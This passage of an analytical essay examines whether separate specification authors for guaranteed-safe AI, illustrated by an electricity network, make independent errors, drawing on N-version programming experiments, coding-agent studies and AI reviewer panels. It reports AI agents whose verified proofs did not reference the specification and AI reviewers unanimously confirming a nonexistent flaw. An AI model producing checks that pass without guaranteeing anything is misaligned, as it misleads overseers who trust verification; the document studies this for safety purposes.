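An author can also forbid everything by default and permit only what people have studied. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" specifications, which are deliberately stricter than necessary. For the network, this could be a list of switching actions that engineers have analysed. An instruction to home batteries isn't on the list, so the verifier refuses it even though no author has thought of the danger. Supporters of GS AI similarly argue that a DNA synthesis machine would have to prove only that each sequence is on a list approved by a safety board, which doesn't require a complete theory of human biology.

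Forgetting an item now causes a refusal instead of an accident. The dangerous mistake is approving a harmful action, and having several authors protects well against it. Suppose each author has a 1% chance of wrongly approving each of 200 harmful actions. One author's list then has an 87% chance of including at least one harmful action, but the chance that two independent authors' lists have any in common is only 2%.

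As with any joint enforcement, the drawback is more refusals of harmless actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one in which blocking most of an agent's individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agent to complete tasks safely.

Conservative lists are the best reply to the argument about omissions, but they don't remove every shared error. Both lists could include an action that was safe when engineers studied it but became dangerous once households installed batteries. Every author would have had the same good reason to approve it.

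### Putting the uncertainty into the model

GS AI allows a distribution over specifications or world models, which helps if at least one candidate includes the battery hazard and the verifier gives that candidate enough weight. If all the candidates come from the same documents, the distribution may cover a wide range of voltage limits and permit rules but give no weight to the battery hazard.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check the specification against every one. The network's engineers could similarly assume that an isolated line may become live at any time, for any reason. A specification that protected crews under that assumption would cover batteries without mentioning them. Its authors would still have to include a variable for whether a person is near the line, but they would no longer have to foresee every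 way the line could become live.

Monitoring can catch some of what the model leaves out. If sensors detect voltage on a line that should be dead, a monitor can switch the network to a backup controller. But the line is live by then, so the monitor is more useful for preventing further accidents than for preventing the first one.

### Narrower tasks

Specification authors have less to overlook when the task is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues list several narrow tasks they consider within reach, including building machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in a permitted area.

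Making each situation easier to foresee reduces the chance of a shared gap much more than having fewer situations does. If there were 10 situations in the earlier example instead of 200, five authors would still have a 27% chance of leaving a shared gap, and it would take ten authors to bring the chance below 1%. With all 200 situations but a miss rate of 10% instead of 50%, five authors would have a 0.2% chance. Author redundancy therefore works best for tasks whose hazards people understand well, even if there are many hazards.

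A narrow specification may also omit the layer beneath what it covers. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Extra authors would probably not have helped if their brief covered only the software. The proposed remedy is to extend specifications down to the hardware, which would close that gap but make the task larger again.

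### What would settle the dispute

An experiment could test which side is right. Researchers would ask one set of perhaps ten teams to specify the same system from the same documents. A second set of ten would specify it starting from different accident records, and each team would build its own hazard list and world model. A separate group would build a more detailed simulator that included hazards missing from the shared documents. A strong planner would then search the simulator for harmful plans that every specification in a set permits.

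Researchers can test the sceptics' claim by tracking the number of shared gaps as they add teams. If the number keeps falling by a similar factor with each team, as in the table's second column, the sceptics are wrong about that kind of system. If it levels off, as in the last column, they are right, and the level measures how much the teams have in common. If it levels off only for teams with shared documents, the operator should pay for different sources before paying for more authors. Repeating the search with weaker planners would show whether a realistic agent would reach the remaining gaps.

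Even this experiment would miss hazards that nobody knows about, since someone has to put each hazard into the simulator. To cover those, researchers would have to archive the finished specifications and check them against later accidents.

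## How often separate authors make the same mistake

The closest evidence comes from programming. Since the late 1970s, researchers have asked people to write the same program separately and counted how often the programs fail on the same input. Nearly all of these experiments gave everyone the same specification, so they measure how often people make the same mistake when turning a specification into code. The Leeds and Bristol teams would turn a brief into formal rules, which is similar work but gives an author more chances to leave something out.

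### Twenty-seven students and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known of these experiments. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. The program had to read up to 100 radar points, work out which of 15 geometric conditions they met, and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

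Each program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program, which had been run on several million tests.

The programs were individually good. Six never failed, and the average program failed 702 of the million tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. Derek Jones calculates on Shape of Code that this would have happened on about 127 tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed.

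For joint enforcement, the most relevant figure is how often both programs in a pair failed on the same test. Knight and Leveson's counts give an average of 13 joint failures per million tests for a randomly chosen pair, so adding a second program would have cut the failure rate by a factor of 54. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been 0.36 joint failures per million tests, and the second program would have cut the rate by a factor of about 1,900.

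Distance between the authors made no obvious difference. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that all the correlated failures involved programs from both universities, which are 3,000 miles apart. One student with more than ten years of professional experience shared failures with a student at the other university who had none.

### Shared failures without shared mistakes

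Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. Two of these faults show that a shared mistake and a shared failure are only loosely connected.

Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. With exact arithmetic the two comparisons are equivalent, but with rounding they sometimes give different answers. Each of the four programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of this mistake, but it made two or more of them fail on the same test only eight times. In the other case, students checking whether three points lie on a straight line remembered that the angle between the points could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every test where the second did.

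Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced some coincident failures to errors that seemed unrelated. Certain unusual inputs caused difficulty in several parts of the problem, so two students' programs could fail on the same input because of mistakes in different parts.

The same could happen on the electricity network. Suppose the Leeds team forgets the maintenance crew, while the Bristol team includes it but assumes that a line can become live from only one end. The mistakes differ, but both specifications permit closing the breaker at the far end. An assessor who compared the teams' errors by type would count them as unrelated and miss the coincident error.

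Some of the dependence may come from the structure of the task rather than from how people think. Peter Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, notes that the interceptor program combines many conditions with "or". A wrong value for one condition has no effect if another condition is true, so mistakes in two programs tend to show up on the same tests, those where the other conditions are false. He estimates that this could make joint failures ten to a hundred times as frequent as the product of the two failure rates, and suggests that the interceptor problem may be close to a worst case.

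Errors in specifications can be masked in a similar way, because a missing clause matters only if every other clause permits the action. Suppose Leeds and Bristol make unrelated omissions that affect fractions a and b of harmful actions, and their shared clauses let through one harmful action in ten. The visible error rates are then a/10 and b/10, and the joint rate is ab/10, which is ten times the product of the visible rates even though the omissions are unrelated.

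Some of Knight and Leveson's critics predicted that better working methods would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson reply that a later NASA experiment, in which four universities wrote 20 programs under a stricter method, also found dependent failures. But methods do seem to affect how many faults programs share. Bishop counts eight similar faults among Knight and Leveson's 27 programs and seven among NASA's 20. Two experiments with flight-control software had only two similar faults each. In both, a coordinator sent every correction of the specification to all teams, but there were also fewer programs in which a fault could recur.

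### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models equipped to write, run and correct code. They used the original specification and the same number of tests. They tried 23 models, spread over five agent systems, in each of three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

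Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 tests, 3.7 times the 115 expected under independence. For the students' programs, the ratio was about ten. The agents' lower ratio does not necessarily mean they shared fewer mistakes, because this count treats a test that two programs fail the same as a test that eighteen fail.

The results for pairs are much worse. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, which leaves 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same tests in 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent system and in 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems. A total of 121 such pairs among 21 failing programs is possible only if 16 of the programs all failed on exactly the same tests. The results for groups of three imply that there were 419 of these tests.

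The table compares the two experiments. The figures for pairs are calculations from the published counts.

| In one million tests | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
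| Average joint failures of a pair | 13 | about 57 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The agents' programs were better individually, but adding a second would have cut the failure rate only about sevenfold, compared with 54-fold for the students. The agents' programs failed together about 550 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. This result comes from one problem and mainly reflects one mistake, so a different problem could give a very different ratio.

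A developer may care more about whether a pair has any shared gap than about how often it fails. Forty-four percent of the agents' programs failed at least once, while about 14% of all pairs had failures that overlapped more than chance would explain. By this measure, a second author removes about two-thirds of the risk.

### One mistake in geometry

Most of the agents' faulty programs went wrong on two of the 15 conditions, both of which check whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead used the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

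The smallest circle containing three points differs from their circumcircle when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If a program uses the circumcircle, it wrongly reports that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

Ron and colleagues' fault analysis supports blaming the specification for only a few of the errors, although they say in their summary of contributions that most can be traced to its weaknesses. The specification leaves open which of two related angles to measure, and the choice sometimes changes the answer because of the rounding rule that every program had to follow. But the requirement that points fit inside a circle is clear, and the agents that used the circumcircle got the geometry wrong. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the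 remaining faults to programming errors too. Knight and Leveson likewise thought that none of the students' shared faults came from the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

The distinction matters for author redundancy because a developer can correct a flawed document or give each team a different one, but neither step removes a misconception about geometry that authors already hold. Someone writing a formal rule about points in a circle could easily write down the circumcircle too, so in this respect the experiment applies well to specifications.

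Ron and colleagues still consider their results strong evidence in favour of redundancy. Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged 173 failures. Voting cannot correct the circle mistake if two of the three programs contain it.

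### Different models, different problems

Two studies from July 2026 cover more problems, and one covers far more. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs in five programming languages for 224 contest problems. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem.

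To measure the value of redundancy, they calculated how much a majority vote would improve reliability if the programs failed independently, and what fraction of that improvement it actually achieved. The fraction was 0.43 for groups of three programs and 0.44 for groups of five. When all the programs came from one model, it fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Mixing programming languages helped a little, while changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference.

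The average program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, and a vote among five programs raised this to 91%. The most independent pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible improvement in groups of three. No combination of models was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone. That last result doesn't carry over to joint enforcement, because a weak second specification can't outvote the first and can only block more actions.

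The share of pairs that failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent was 66% on ordinary tests and 72% on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The hazards that specification authors overlook are more likely to resemble edge cases than ordinary tests.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. The task depended on how values were arranged on a grid, and these programs considered only overall quantities such as the grid's size. A test suite can therefore make authors look more independent than they are.

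The study did not include the largest models of the time. The stronger models it did include had less in common with other models, but separate programs from one strong model still tended to fail together. Better models may therefore make it more useful to have redundancy between developers, but not much more useful to run one model twice.

### A human and a machine

In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to joint enforcement, because they counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed. For three problems, they compared thousands of programs that people had submitted to a contest website with programs from 14 language models. For each kind of pair, they calculated how many times lower the pair's failure rate was than a single program's.

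The table gives their results for two of the problems, after they removed the least reliable programs to bring the average failure rate down to the level shown.

| Problem | Failure rate of one program | Two people | Two AI programs | One of each | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 10⁻⁴ | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors | 10⁻⁵ | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

At these levels most of the remaining programs were perfect, so a few faulty ones determine each figure. Whether human pairs or AI pairs rank higher varies by problem. Pairing a person with an AI generally gave the best result, and for some sets of programs it did better than if the two had failed independently, as Littlewood and Miller's model allows.

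One of the shared human mistakes resembles the forgotten maintenance crew. In the 3n+1 problem, a program receives two numbers and has to examine every number between them. About 43% of the human programs failed on 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, compared with about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models. The tests cover every pair with a first number from 1 to 100 and a second from 1 to 50, and the first number is larger in exactly 3,725 of those pairs. The programmers had probably assumed that the smaller number would always come first.

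Thousands of people working separately left out the same case, while the commercial models mostly included it. This is encouraging for teams that mix people and models, but the models may have learned about the case from years of online discussion, which won't exist for a new network's brief. The models did much worse than people on the third problem. On nearly every test, more than a fifth of the AI programs failed, apparently because they got details such as the output format wrong.

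### What a shared specification hides

All of these studies judge a program by the specification its author received. If that specification omits a hazard, the programs and the reference program used to check them omit it too, and the experiment records no failure. The Leeds and Bristol specifications have to match what people intended, so a gap in the teams' shared brief causes the same error in both. In this respect, the programming experiments understate how many mistakes specification authors would share.

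Bishop's review describes several experiments that bear on how many errors come from a shared specification. In one, three teams wrote software to shut down a reactor, and 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed most of the programmers' own faults but only two of the specification faults, which made up 10 of the 18 that remained.

Comparing two specifications with a solver would filter errors in much the same way. It exposes mistakes that only one team made, so the errors that remain are disproportionately ones that both teams made. An error rate measured before the comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the remaining errors are related.

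The experiments may also overstate how often specification authors would make the same mistake. The student programmers had to implement the 15 conditions in the document and had no reason to look for others. A specification author can consult accident reports, talk to line workers or draw on an earlier job. Two teams that do this separately could differ more than the students did, but how much they differ depends on how closely the brief and the world model constrain them.

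### Specifications from separate authors

Direct evidence is scarce, partly because the field's standard definition, quoted in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014), requires the programs to come "from the same initial specification". That survey's overview of the subject cites only one work on introducing diversity while the specifications are being written. Of the nine experiments in Bishop's table, only two used more than one specification.

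John Kelly and Algirdas Avizienis ran one of the two experiments in the early 1980s. They obtained 18 programs from three specifications, one in English and two in more formal notations. On 100 tests, a single program failed 27% of the time and a group of three failed 20%, a very small improvement. But the tests may have been chosen for difficulty, and Knight and Leveson note that one person wrote all three specifications, so they differed only in notation. The result is a warning about translating one person's understanding into several languages, but it is almost no evidence about separate authors.

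The other was the Project on Diverse Software, in which three teams, in England, Norway and Finland, each wrote a program for a simple reactor protection system, using two specifications between them. The programmers were experienced, and every fault found by comparing the finished programs came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements rather than a design error. Because the teams interpreted the gaps differently, five faults appeared in only one program and two appeared in two of the three.

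This is the most hopeful result for author redundancy, because it concerns the right kind of error and most of the errors were not shared. However, it is based on seven faults in a simple system. The teams found these faults by comparing programs, so the result includes only gaps that made at least one program behave differently from the others, and would not include a hazard that all three teams overlooked.

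C. V. Ramamoorthy and colleagues came closest to the arrangement that the network's operator would use. As Knight and Leveson describe it, two independent authors wrote specifications in a formal language, and the researchers then used mathematical techniques to check whether the two were consistent. They found errors and repaired them before any programming began, which is good evidence that comparison finds mistakes. But the researchers assumed that the authors were independent and did not look for errors that both had made, so the experiment can't be used to estimate joint doubt.

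Bishop doubted that separate specifications were worth writing routinely. He was unsure that they would reduce common faults and saw a risk that they would not be equivalent. Programs that vote need equivalent specifications, because otherwise two correct programs can disagree. Joint enforcement can tolerate the difference, though it causes more refusals, so his second objection matters less here than his first.

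Formalised mathematics gives a rough idea of how often authors inherit errors from their sources. In the audit of 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, 18 of the formal statements (36%) were faulty, 11 because of the formaliser's own mistakes and 7 because of omissions inherited from the paper. Suppose a second formaliser made personal mistakes at the same rate as the first, but independently, and always copied the paper's omissions. Both statements would then be faulty about 19% of the time, compared with 13% if all the errors were independent. A careful second formaliser might lower the figure by noticing some of the missing assumptions, since most were trivial. But personal mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, which would raise it.

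For AI authors, the nearest measurement is the experiment by Dai and colleagues, in which a single model wrote both versions of each specification. More than half of the matching specifications were wrong. Two different models should do somewhat better, because they share fewer failures than two runs of the same model.

### A test on past accidents

Researchers could measure joint doubt directly from past accidents. They would collect cases in which an approved action caused harm, along with the documents that engineers had beforehand. For each case, two teams who had never heard of the accident would write separate specifications from those documents, and a solver would check whether each specification permits the harmful action. Any specification that permits it would be wrong, because the action is known to have caused harm, so the experiment would not depend on a reference specification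 with gaps of its own.

Testing whether teams make mistakes independently takes many cases, but not an unreasonable number. Suppose each team misses the hazard 10% of the time. In 200 cases, independent teams would both miss it in about two on average. If one brief in ten were misleading, as in the earlier example with a joint doubt of 3.25%, both would miss it in six or seven on average. The chance that both teams miss it in five or more cases is about 5% if they are independent and about 78% if one brief in ten is misleading.

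Every accident involves a hazard that somebody has already overlooked, so testing only on accidents would exaggerate how often teams miss a hazard. The researchers should therefore include near misses in which existing rules prevented an accident, and report the two groups separately. They could afford to run hundreds of cases with AI authors, but would need to use accidents that happened after the models' training data ended. Repeating part of the experiment with one human team and one AI author would show whether the advantage Almeida and colleagues found in mixed pairs extends to omissions nobody has discussed online.

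Such an experiment could measure joint doubts of a few per cent, but it could not justify a claim of one in a million, which would take millions of cases. Butler and Finelli likewise conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability life-critical systems require, no experiment can justify assuming that separate versions of a program fail independently.

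## How much independence a developer could demonstrate

A regulator deciding about one electricity network can't wait for hundreds of experiments on past accidents. It has to judge the Leeds and Bristol teams by what the operator can show about them, and the operator might present several different things as independence.

Separation of people means the teams did not talk to each other or see each other's drafts. Separation of sources means they worked from different requirements, hazard analyses, world models, training, tools and reviewers. Independence of errors means finding the Leeds specification inadequate would not change the assessor's doubt about the Bristol one. The side claim in a safety case is that errors are independent in this sense, and only this independence justifies multiplying the two doubts.

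A developer can use contracts, access logs and dated drafts to prove that the teams were separate. A list of what each team used can show much of how separate their sources were. But whether the teams' errors are independent is a matter of probability, so the assessor has to infer it.

### Why separate rooms are not enough

Forbidding contact stops one team from copying the other's mistake, but both may still make the same mistake for the same reason. The coding agents that Ron and colleagues tested came from different vendors, but they shared a specification document, much of their training data and some model lineages. That may help explain why most of their faulty programs failed on exactly the same tests.

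Teams can also influence each other through the client. If Leeds asks whether the permit records are always up to date, the operator will probably send its answer to both teams, out of fairness. If the operator wrongly answers "yes", both specifications will rely on records that are sometimes out of date. Replying only to Leeds would keep the mistake out of the Bristol text, but Bristol would also miss every correct answer. The operator should at least keep a log of questions and answers for the assessor to read.

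### An audit of what the teams share

If two specifications share a source, the chance that both are wrong is at least the chance that the source has a serious fault. Suppose that chance is 1% for a shared hazard list. Using two separate lists, each with a 1% chance of a serious fault and with independent faults, would lower the chance that both are faulty to 0.01%. An audit therefore goes through the shared sources one at a time. An audit for the network might look like this.

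| Source | How to separate it | Main cost | What stays common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Control-room staff write one, maintenance staff the other | Someone must reconcile conflicting instructions | Decisions that need a single answer, such as when to disconnect a hospital |
| Hazard analysis | Leeds starts from equipment failures, Bristol from accident reports | A second study | Hazards that the industry has not met yet |
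| Training | Bristol hires engineers from railways or from abroad | Newcomers need time to learn the network | Electrical theory and national law |
| Live data | One text relies on permit records, the other on earthing switches | Sensors on every line | The link to the control room |
| Tools | Different specification languages, solvers and AI assistants | Translation before the texts can be compared | The translator |
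| Reviewers | A separate panel for each team | Few people are qualified | Habits of the profession |
| World model | Each team lists the variables it needs before the operator builds the model | A larger model and harder proofs | The finished model |

The world model is the hardest to separate, because a solver can compare two specifications only if they use the same variables. If Leeds writes about the current in a line and Bristol writes about whether the line is "dead", somebody has to state how current relates to "dead", and that statement is part of a shared world model.

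Collecting each team's list of variables before building the model at least lets the teams decide separately what to include. The model then lacks a variable for work permits only if neither team asked for one. If only the other team asked for one, Leeds will still see it, which may remind Leeds about the crews. That makes the network safer, but the Leeds text is no longer evidence of what Leeds would have thought of alone.

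Joint enforcement, unlike comparison, can do without a common model. The verifier could check the Leeds specification against a model built in Leeds, check the Bristol one against a model built in Bristol, and allow only actions that pass both. An action is then safe if either team got both its specification and its model right. With 5% doubt in each specification and 1% in each model, each team's doubt is at most 6%. If the teams' errors were independent, the joint figure would be at most 0.36%, compared with 1.25% when they share one model. (Both figures leave out the proof checker.)

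The operator would pay for a second model and could no longer compare the texts directly. A reasonable compromise is for the teams to share the electrical equations, which engineers understand well, and separately model where people are and what they might be doing.

An audit also needs records. A programmer's blog post, *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (nikomatsakis, 2026), describes having an AI agent save a file with every judgement, listing the inputs it used and its reasons. An automatic check confirms that the file exists and that the inputs are accurate, but it can't assess the reasons. If an input changes, the agent has to reconsider its judgement. If both teams kept such files for every clause, an assessor could compare the lists of inputs to see where they overlap.

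The mathematical toolkit that Ammann describes in ARIA's thesis would keep both abandoned and successful branches. With that history, an assessor could confirm that Bristol wrote its crew rule before anyone there saw the Leeds text. But neither kind of record includes what an engineer learned at university or a language model learned in training.

### Planting known gaps

The operator can measure shared errors directly by removing 40 known hazards from the documents for a practice network and asking both teams to specify that network. The operator then counts the hazards for which each team writes a rule anyway. Unlike a comparison of the two finished specifications, this test detects hazards that both teams miss.

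Suppose Leeds misses 12 of the 40 hazards and Bristol misses 10, with 7 in common. If the teams' errors were independent, we would expect both to miss about 3 of the same hazards (12 × 10 / 40), and the chance of 7 or more would be about 0.3%. The assessor would therefore have good evidence of dependence. Bristol misses 58% of the hazards that Leeds misses but only 25% overall, which gives a rough measure of that dependence.

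Even if none of the 40 hazards escaped both teams, the true rate of joint misses could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Those hazards were also already known, so they are probably easier to think of than the ones that matter most. And a low rate per hazard would not show that either specification is adequate, because a single shared gap is enough to make both inadequate.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the accuracy of each AI judge on a panel and find mistakes that the judges share. In their main panel of ten, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared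 errors.

### Estimating what nobody found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking what fraction of a second catch is marked. The operator could apply this method, called capture–recapture, to hazards.

Suppose Leeds lists 30 hazards, Bristol lists 24, and 18 are on both lists. Bristol found 18 of Leeds's 30, or 60%. If Bristol finds 60% of all hazards, its 24 imply a total of 40:

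estimated total = (found by Leeds × found by Bristol) / found by both = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

The teams found 36 different hazards between them, so about 4 remain that neither found. Joint doubt depends on exactly these hazards, and this method estimates their number without planted hazards.

But the estimate assumes that the teams find hazards independently, which is the claim in dispute. Suppose the network has 60 hazards, but the shared documents give no hint of 20, so neither team finds those. Leeds finds 75% of the other 40 and Bristol finds 60%, independently. The counts are again 30, 24 and 18, and the estimate is again 40, but 24 hazards remain unfound instead of 4. The developer cannot tell from the two lists which case is true.

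Teams that deliberately look in different places cause the opposite error. If Leeds concentrates on equipment and Bristol on people, they might have only 6 hazards in common, and the formula would give a total of 120. The diversity that makes a second team valuable therefore also inflates the estimate. With a third team, the operator could check whether particular pairs overlap unusually often, but it would still have to assume something about the hazards that all three miss. When the teams share most of their sources, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum. If the formula estimates that 30 hazards remain, the specifications are not ready.

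### Why few disagreements prove little

The operator could also track how many differences the solver finds. If there are 200 hazards and each team independently misses 2% of them, the solver will find about 8 hazards that one text covers and the other doesn't, and there will almost certainly be no shared gap. If the shared documents instead omit 40 of the hazards, so that both teams miss those, and each team independently misses 2.5% of the rest, the solver will again find about 8 differences, but there will be 40 shared gaps.

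A falling count is just as ambiguous. If the solver finds 30 differences in March, 12 in May and 3 in July, both texts may have improved. But if the teams saw the results each time, they may simply have made their texts more alike. The trend is evidence of improvement only if the teams revise their texts without seeing the comparison.

Changes to the network are more informative. When households start to install batteries, one team will probably write a rule before the other, and the solver will report a difference. If a year passes with no such report, the assessor should check both specifications for a battery rule, since either both teams added the same one or neither noticed the change. Near misses also help. If an operator had to stop an action by hand that both specifications allowed, that is direct evidence of a shared gap. On a well-run network, near misses may take years to accumulate.

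### AI systems as authors and reviewers

A developer that uses AI to write specifications can easily keep the authors separate. It can run two copies of a model in sealed environments and show the logs to anyone who asks. But the copies have the same weights and training, so separating them does very little to show that their errors are independent.

Using different models helps, though it is hard to know how much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate is higher for models that share a developer or base architecture, and for more accurate models. A developer who picks the two best models may therefore pick two that make the same mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse in programs written for contest problems, where stronger models had less in common with other models, so the effect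 may depend on the task.

Even a different type of model may not provide enough independence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares specialised decision models with general language models at grading work against written criteria, and finds that their errors are correlated. The correlation persisted with each vendor's more expensive models and with a second vendor's decision model. Possible causes include shared training and a tendency to read the criteria too literally, but the data can't separate them. The cause may also be conventions that nobody wrote down, in which case a new model would not help because the fault is in the written criteria.

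Developers often divide the work among several agents that all run the same model. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) describes a system of seven such agents, in which one writes specifications, another writes programs and a third works on the proofs. An internal audit found that about 27% of the components that passed the verifier had no guarantee that referred to the specification. For example, a proof might show only that a result was not negative, while a correct definition of the result went unused in another file. Some of these proofs may still have been meaningful, since an agent can state a sound requirement without referring to the specification.

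Vempaty and colleagues then had the system reject such components automatically. On two sets of programming tasks, 11% and 15% of the programs that passed every check still failed hidden tests. If the tests and the verification tools were correct, the specifications for those programs must have allowed wrong outputs. The experiment didn't test specifications written by a different model for comparison, so it can't show how many of the errors a second author would have prevented.

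The same fault occurs in mathematics. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper.

The best evidence on review across model families comes from a month-long search for software flaws, reported in *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026). AI agents tried to disprove one another's findings, and a model from another family then reviewed the findings that held up. For one library, that model found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that reviewers from the first family had approved, along with three bugs those reviewers had missed. With only 19 fixes, the true error rate could be from about 3% to 40%. Some of the benefit may also have come from a fresh look rather than a different family, and the study did not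 test the two separately.

Agarwal also reports that more than 80 agents, including ten assigned to check this one finding, agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw that did not exist. Their agreement ended only when a new agent compiled and tested the software. In another case, the reviewers unanimously rejected a flaw that turned out to be real. One realistic simulation of the proposed switching action on the network may therefore be more useful than another dozen AI reviewers.

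AI reviewers do have the advantage that a developer can control exactly what they know. Agarwal gave some reviewers only the claim, so that the argument for it wouldn't sway them. In a test described in kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers*, the experimenter removed the theorems and documentation from a verified program before asking Claude to look for bugs, in case Claude gave up early because it knew the code had been proved correct. An operator could likewise hide from each reviewer that Leeds and Bristol agree.

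An assessor can also run an AI author hundreds of times on documents with planted gaps, which no human team would tolerate. AI authors may share more errors than people do, but their shared errors are easier to measure, at least for hazards that an assessor can plant.

### The Anthropic and Theorem proofs

The largest recent verification project shows how much separation a developer can achieve without hiring a second author. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a software verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

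Those properties came from existing fuzz tests; Claude did not choose them. Fuzz tests are programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project restated each test's expected outcome as a property of the compiled program: no input under 64 MB would cause a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that the conversion from tests to specifications was automatic.

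The tests predate the project, so nobody wrote them to make a proof easy, and Claude could not weaken a property that it found hard to prove. This separates specification from proof well, but it doesn't provide author redundancy, because each of the 239 test programs had only one specification. If a test never calls a library function, the specification derived from that test doesn't cover the function either.

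All the proofs also depend on the same model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the processor and Linux parts of this model each need separate validation. A mistake in either part could undermine every proof. OpenNET notes that the formal treatment leaves out problems caused by multithreading, dynamic linking and misbehaving hardware.

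Two smaller parts of the project come closer to using a separate author. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to RFC 1950, a published standard. The project also produced an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it behaves like CPython, the standard implementation. It then tested this by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and OpenNET describes the roughly 850 mismatches as known edge cases. Since other people wrote CPython, this comparison could reveal a misunderstanding on the project's side.

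By contrast, a tool in Theorem's earlier project *lf-lean* generates the specification from the source code. That suits its purpose of checking that a translation behaves like the original. But if the original has a bug, the specification requires the translation to have it too, so it isn't an independent check on what the program should do.

Anthropic has invited independent verification and published some of the proofs, the components that the proofs assume are correct, and specifications for programs it could not verify. Rerunning the proof checker would be easy but would mostly repeat what Rocq has already confirmed. A second model of the processor and Linux, written without reference to the first, would be more useful because comparing the two could reveal mistakes that affect all 239 results.

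### Who appoints the teams

If the network's operator hires both teams, they share a motive to write permissive rules, because every refusal costs the operator money and both teams would like another contract. When a rule is a close call, even honest teams will tend to choose the more permissive version, which makes coincident errors more likely.

The operator can also choose among finished specifications. Suppose it quietly commissions six, each with an independent 10% chance of omitting the crew rule, and submits the two that refuse the fewest actions. If the specifications without the rule always refuse fewer, the operator will submit two of them whenever there are at least two. The chance of that is:

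1 − 0.9⁶ − 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 11.4%

Two specifications chosen at random would both lack the rule only 1% of the time. The selected pair is slightly worse than a single random specification, even though all six teams worked independently. Selection is especially tempting with AI authors because another attempt costs little. One remedy is to require the operator to register every commission before work begins and then enforce or disclose every specification it receives.

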